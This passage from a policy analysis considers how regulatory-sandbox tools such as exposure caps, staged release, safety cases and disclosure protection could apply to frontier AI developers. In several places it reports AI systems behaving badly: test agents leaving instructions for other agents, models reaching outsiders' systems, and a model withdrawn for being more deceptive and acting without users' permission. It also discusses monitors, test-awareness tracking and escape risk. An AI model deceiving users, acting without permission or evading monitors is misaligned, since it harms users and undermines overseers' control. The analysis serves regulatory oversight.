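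Now suppose one user gets the same model to help steal €50 million from people who never joined the test. The loss is 250 times the supposed maximum. A correct limit has to include harm to outsiders:

maximum total harm = *N* × (*c* + *h*)

Here *N* is the number of users, *c* is the most each user can lose, and *h* is the most harm each user can do to others. For Keystone, *h* was small. For a model that can carry out most steps of a cyberattack, nobody can say how large *h* is, so the formula gives no useful limit.

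Admitting fewer users still makes misuse less likely, but it doesn't reduce the harm in the worst case. If one person in 10,000 would misuse the model, a random group of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including such a person, while a group of 10 has a 0.1% chance. The regulator would also need to estimate how common and how harmful misuse is, which a cap is supposed to make unnecessary. Vetting users carefully could reduce the risk further, but would make them less representative of the public.

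A model can harm outsiders even when it has no users. AISI's test had no customers, so the maximum loss under the original formula would have been zero. The assumption that losses simply add up also failed, because the 122 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

A developer may also lose control of *N* if people copy the model. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers needed to run it on their own computers. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites. After that, approving only 1,000 users would have offered little protection. Anderljung and colleagues add that thieves could steal a model before its release, when the official number of users is still zero.

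A developer cannot repay every loss. Even where money could compensate for the harm, victims may struggle to prove which model was involved, or the damage may exceed the company's assets.

Hosted access gives a developer much more control. Users send requests to a model on the developer's computers, so the developer can switch it off for one person or, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, for everyone. A cap then applies to a known group of users, and the developer can also limit how long they use the model, how much they spend and which outside systems it can reach.

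The developer still has to notice a problem before it can respond. If Maren lets its assistant send up to 20 outside messages a day for each of 1,000 users, a fault that goes unnoticed for three days can affect at most 60,000 messages. If it goes unnoticed for 210 days, roughly as long as Anthropic took to find its January incident, it can affect up to 4.2 million. The daily cap limits what the model does, but it doesn't limit the harm, because a single message could be very damaging.

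Hosting doesn't completely prevent copying either. In 2023, Stanford researchers used answers from an OpenAI model to train another model to imitate ChatGPT, for less than $600. Such a copy may be less capable than the original, but the original's developer can't switch it off.

An exposure cap is most reliable when the developer hosts the model, the possible losses are financial and fall on users, and the model can act only through channels the developer controls. These conditions can hold for a shopping assistant but not for a downloadable model that can help with cyberattacks.

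### Which parts of a sandbox can transfer

| Part of a fintech sandbox | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A case officer who coordinates the regulator's specialists | Transferable | A frontier developer also needs one contact who can bring in experts on different risks |
| Written guidance on how rules apply | Transferable | It needs no customers or licence, provided that the government has published its requirements |
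| Selection of firms that need support | Not transferable | The most capable models usually come from companies that need the least help |
| Restricted licence | Not transferable | Frontier developers normally have no full licence to scale down |
| Waiver of a rule | Not transferable | Few rules prevent the release of a general-purpose model |
| Protection from fines | Transferable with changes | It could attract large companies, but should cover only faults they disclose |
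| Testing plan | Transferable with changes | Nobody can list every use, so the plan should focus on dangerous capabilities and on containing the test itself |
| Supervision during the test | Transferable with changes | It has to start during training and internal use, and someone must be able to stop a run immediately |
| Exposure cap | Transferable with changes | It can limit users' own losses on a hosted model, but not harm to outsiders or the spread of copies |
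| Compensation for customers | Transferable with changes | It can cover many financial losses, but victims may be outsiders and some harm is permanent |
| Plan for ending the test | Transferable with changes | A developer can switch off a hosted model but can't recall copies |
| Exit report | Transferable with changes | It applies to one version with particular tools, and the public version must leave out dangerous details |
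| Endorsement that attracts investors | Not transferable | Investors already know the leading developers |

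## Proposals for engaging frontier developers before release

A frontier developer could get a case officer and written guidance without a licence, but someone still has to decide whether its model is ready for release. Some proposals give that decision to a regulator, as with medicines. Others leave it to the developer, which would be expected to accept outside checks, explain its reasoning or release the model gradually.

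### Approval with early meetings

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for licensing frontier models. A developer would need a licence to release a model widely, and perhaps another to develop it, because someone could steal the model before its release. They did not think the models of the time justified licensing, which they said would make sense only if evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other regulation looked inadequate.

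The evidence of possible harm is much stronger now. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety framework. It is harder to say whether other regulation is inadequate, because the United States hasn't tried compulsory federal audits and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026.

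*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines approval regulation, in which a regulator sets the minimum experiments a company must run and decides whether to grant permission based at least partly on the results. Early meetings work well here because the regulator can say which experiment would support approval. Maren, for example, could agree with the regulator on a set of hacking tests before starting training.

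Carpenter and Ezell found four ways in which frontier AI fits approval regulation badly. Some of these problems have since become smaller.

| What approval needs | The problem in 2024 | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A model's abilities change with new tools or further training | Laws define frontier models by training computation, but a model can still change after testing |
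| Some idea of the possible harms | Nobody could list the harms or say how likely they were | Governments have tested dozens of models, but Anthropic's own checks missed the severe behaviour in its incidents |
| Harm that doesn't spread | A model can affect people who never used it | Models under test have reached outsiders' systems, so approval at launch can come too late |
| A company that answers for the product | Different companies train, adapt and sell it | EU law makes some suppliers share technical information, but responsibility remains divided |

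Tests have probably improved enough to support approval rules based on a model's hacking ability, because testers can agree on tasks and see whether the model completes them. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will escape its developer's control. Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from other forms of AI regulation and from better tests, which still seems sensible for the risk of losing control. A regulator that approved models without reliable tests could give customers false confidence.

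US officials would also need legal authority. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block a permit requirement unless an existing or new statute authorized it.

OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for binding rules. On OpenAI's behalf, Lehane (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026) called for mandatory national requirements based on models' capabilities. Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set the pace of frontier development and limit how fast AI can improve itself. In an earlier essay, quoted by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, Amodei said the government should be able to block a dangerous model, with safeguards against political favouritism.

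Amodei's plan includes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use an especially advanced model to improve its successors, according to La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA*. The wait would cover some internal use, which a licence for public release would not cover.

### A better voluntary channel

A more modest option is to keep the voluntary tests under Executive Order 14409 and improve how officials run them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps set the secret threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the process could catch a technical mistake.

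Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres have long-term relationships with their sponsoring agencies, but are run by universities, other nonprofits or companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services after an outside assessment.

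NIST would also publish criteria for the trusted partners that receive models early. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. NIST might require, for example, that a partner run critical infrastructure and have staff who can repair the flaws a model finds.

Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money, but replies that the centres already have government contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This answers only part of the objection, because the staff have other work and the access period lasts at most 30 days.

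The centres would not depend on developers for money, and the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed the advantage of such independence. But they would depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and has its own dispute with Anthropic, so they could correct a technical error more easily than resist political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* instead proposes a new research centre for the Commerce Department. Such a centre could compete with industry for staff more easily than a government office can.

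Officials could also disclose more without revealing the secret tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether a review applies to them. Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress. Such a summary could include how many models officials tested and how many they restricted.

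### Staged release instead of an exposure cap

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a small group, then adds users as evidence accumulates. This approach is the closest substitute for an exposure cap, though it doesn't limit the worst-case loss.

Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and expanded that to about 200 on 2 June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers.

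OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's features as well as who could use it. It classified the model as Critical on 1 September and began giving selected organisations access two days later. Paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers and planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

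| Model | How access widened | Who decided | Known basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From about 50 organisations to about 200 | Anthropic | The model's value to defenders, with no known public test for adding more |
| GPT-5.6 | From about 20 companies to general release | OpenAI, after the government gave what Axios called a green light | No published test results |
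| GPT-6 Astra | From selected organisations to paying users, without the full cyber features | OpenAI | OpenAI's own assessment of the model and its safeguards |

A limited release stage can reveal accidental faults quickly, provided someone notices them. If 200 organisations each use a model 50 times a day, a fault that appears independently in one use in 10,000 has a 63% chance of occurring at least once on the first day and a 95% chance within three days.

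But vetted organisations are unlikely to attack anyone, so a month without incidents is little evidence of how criminals would use the model. A developer should therefore add hostile tests and say in advance what result would justify the next stage. Maren might promise to widen access only if outside testers search for a universal jailbreak for 40 hours and don't find one.

### Safety cases before training continues

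*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. To support a claim that a training run can't harm outsiders, Maren would have to show that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt and that staff could stop the run in time. A reviewer could then look for the weakest part of the argument.

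OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that stop a run, store records where an agent can't alter them, and use monitors that can pause a run automatically. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

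OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI also says frontier training should now take place without live internet access.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that every developer show it has adequate safeguards before building models beyond agreed capability limits, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposal doesn't include a new law or compulsory government checks.

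A developer that writes and judges its own safety case may simply defend a decision it has already made. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that its safety case was prepared on the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

AI safety cases can also exaggerate the benefit of using several safeguards. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets through. If all three miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through. An outside reviewer should therefore test the safeguards together, not just multiply the developer's figures.

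### Protection for early disclosure

A developer that finds a dangerous fault has a reason to hide it if disclosure leads to a fine. The US Federal Aviation Administration reduces this problem through a voluntary disclosure programme. A company can normally avoid a civil penalty if it reports an accidental violation before the agency discovers it, stops the violation at once and agrees on a lasting fix.

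Similar protection for AI developers would have to be generous. Suppose Maren faces a €600 million fine for a fault and thinks the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering it. Silence costs €120 million on average, so halving the fine for companies that report wouldn't persuade Maren if it considered only the money. Disclosure is cheaper when:

fine after disclosure < chance of discovery × fine for a hidden fault

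Here the regulator would have to cut the fine by more than 80%. It could offer a smaller reduction if embedded assessors made discovery more likely or the law punished concealment more heavily.

Generous protection could reward carelessness or encourage companies to report long lists of vague risks just to gain immunity. The regulator could limit this by protecting only faults that the developer describes in enough detail for others to reproduce. Protection should end if the developer misses the agreed date for a fix.

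### An illustrative timetable

The following illustrative timetable combines several of these ideas for Maren's next model. It is not a published proposal. The "office" could be the EU's AI Office or a US agency, if a law gave it the necessary powers.

| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Maren notifies the office of a training run due to start in week 4. It sends a safety case for the run and up to ten written questions. |
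| 4 | The office replies in writing. It lists the tests it wants and the results that would lead to restrictions. Training begins if the office accepts the safety case. |
| 12 | An outside assessor examines a checkpoint and tests the monitoring and network barriers. |
| 20 | Training ends. Government testers get the model for 30 days, with and without safeguards, while Maren runs its own final tests. |
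| 25 | The assessor has repeated a sample of the tests, and the office sends Maren its written findings. |
| 26 | If there is no serious finding, Maren gives hosted access to 200 vetted organisations. |
| 30 | The office and the assessor have reviewed the records from this stage. Maren releases the model widely unless they found a serious fault. |

In week 0, Maren could ask, for example, whether safeguards that block 98% of attempted cyberattacks are enough. The office might reply that they are enough only if monitors can also detect repeated attempts and suspend the user within an hour. Maren would then have 16 weeks of training in which to build those monitors.

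The office would need a rule for bad results. It could record a minor fault and set a date for fixing it, but a serious fault would stop the release. Maren would receive written reasons and could ask for a new test within 14 days of fixing the fault. If the model passed, the restriction would end. Maren could appeal to a court at any point, and the restriction would expire after 60 days unless the office renewed it with new reasons. The Center for American Progress recommends a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

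If Maren's own final tests take four weeks, it could release the model in week 24 without this timetable. The timetable delays its first sales by two weeks and its wide release by six, which is a long time when the leading model typically keeps first place for about seven weeks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, argued that a 30-day government review need not delay releases because companies can run it alongside their other preparations, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Most of the six-week delay here comes from the limited release, when Maren already has some paying customers.

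### Four ways the timetable could fail

If the scheme were voluntary, Maren could decline to join. hightechir's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* warns that companies may feel forced to join the US framework because participants help choose trusted partners, or that the framework may become irrelevant because nothing forces them to join. Quick answers and protection from fines would make joining more attractive to Maren, but a company that expected to lose most of its lead might still refuse. Only a legal duty would solve this, but one country's law may not reach a foreign developer that publishes its model online.

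An adverse finding could also have no effect. The US order can't make a finding binding because it rules out mandatory preclearance, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains. Companies do sometimes hold back a model voluntarily. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and acted without users' permission, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and still had a new model to sell, and a binding rule matters more when a developer has nothing else to offer.

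Staffing is also a problem. Suppose five developers each release four qualifying models a year, and each review takes ten specialists six weeks. The office would need 1,200 weeks of work a year, or about 26 specialists working 46 weeks each. At $300,000 per specialist, including overheads, they would cost $7.8 million. That is most of the current US centre's $10 million budget, which would also have to cover computing and answering questions. Sacks said the order was meant for large jumps in cyber capability, not routine updates. A similar limit would reduce the work, but someone would still have to check that an update was routine.

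Finally, advice could become an unofficial licence with no right of appeal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to release a model as capable as Mythos. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who control a company's route to market could demand concessions unrelated to safety, including limits on speech.

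The written criteria, deadlines and appeal in the timetable would achieve little if an official could still phone Maren and ask it to wait, or use export controls on the same model. A law would have to make the office's procedure the normal way to restrict a release, and require officials to record any request made outside it. In an emergency, officials could act first, but they should have to justify the decision to a court within days.

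### Whether such schemes favour large companies

Reviews can protect established developers from competition. If a review costs $3 million in staff time, that is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.015% for one earning $20 billion. Large developers can also influence the requirements. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed its unpublished framework with selected companies and largely excluded smaller and open-source developers. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form their own safety standards body by early 2027.

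Supporters can reply that revenue thresholds exempt most small companies, and that published requirements help newcomers most because the largest developers already talk to officials. Partly for this reason, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework. The office could also charge smaller developers less, as the European Medicines Agency does.

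This reply is strong for companies whose models are well behind the frontier. It is weaker for a small company that builds a very capable model, because a revenue-based exemption would exempt a dangerous model from review. A capability-based threshold would cover that model, but the company would then need more help from the office than Maren does.

Open-source developers can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, but they could host it for the limited stage and publish the weights only afterwards. This would preserve most of the benefits of open release, but the office would have to be stricter about the last step than it is with Maren's hosted model.
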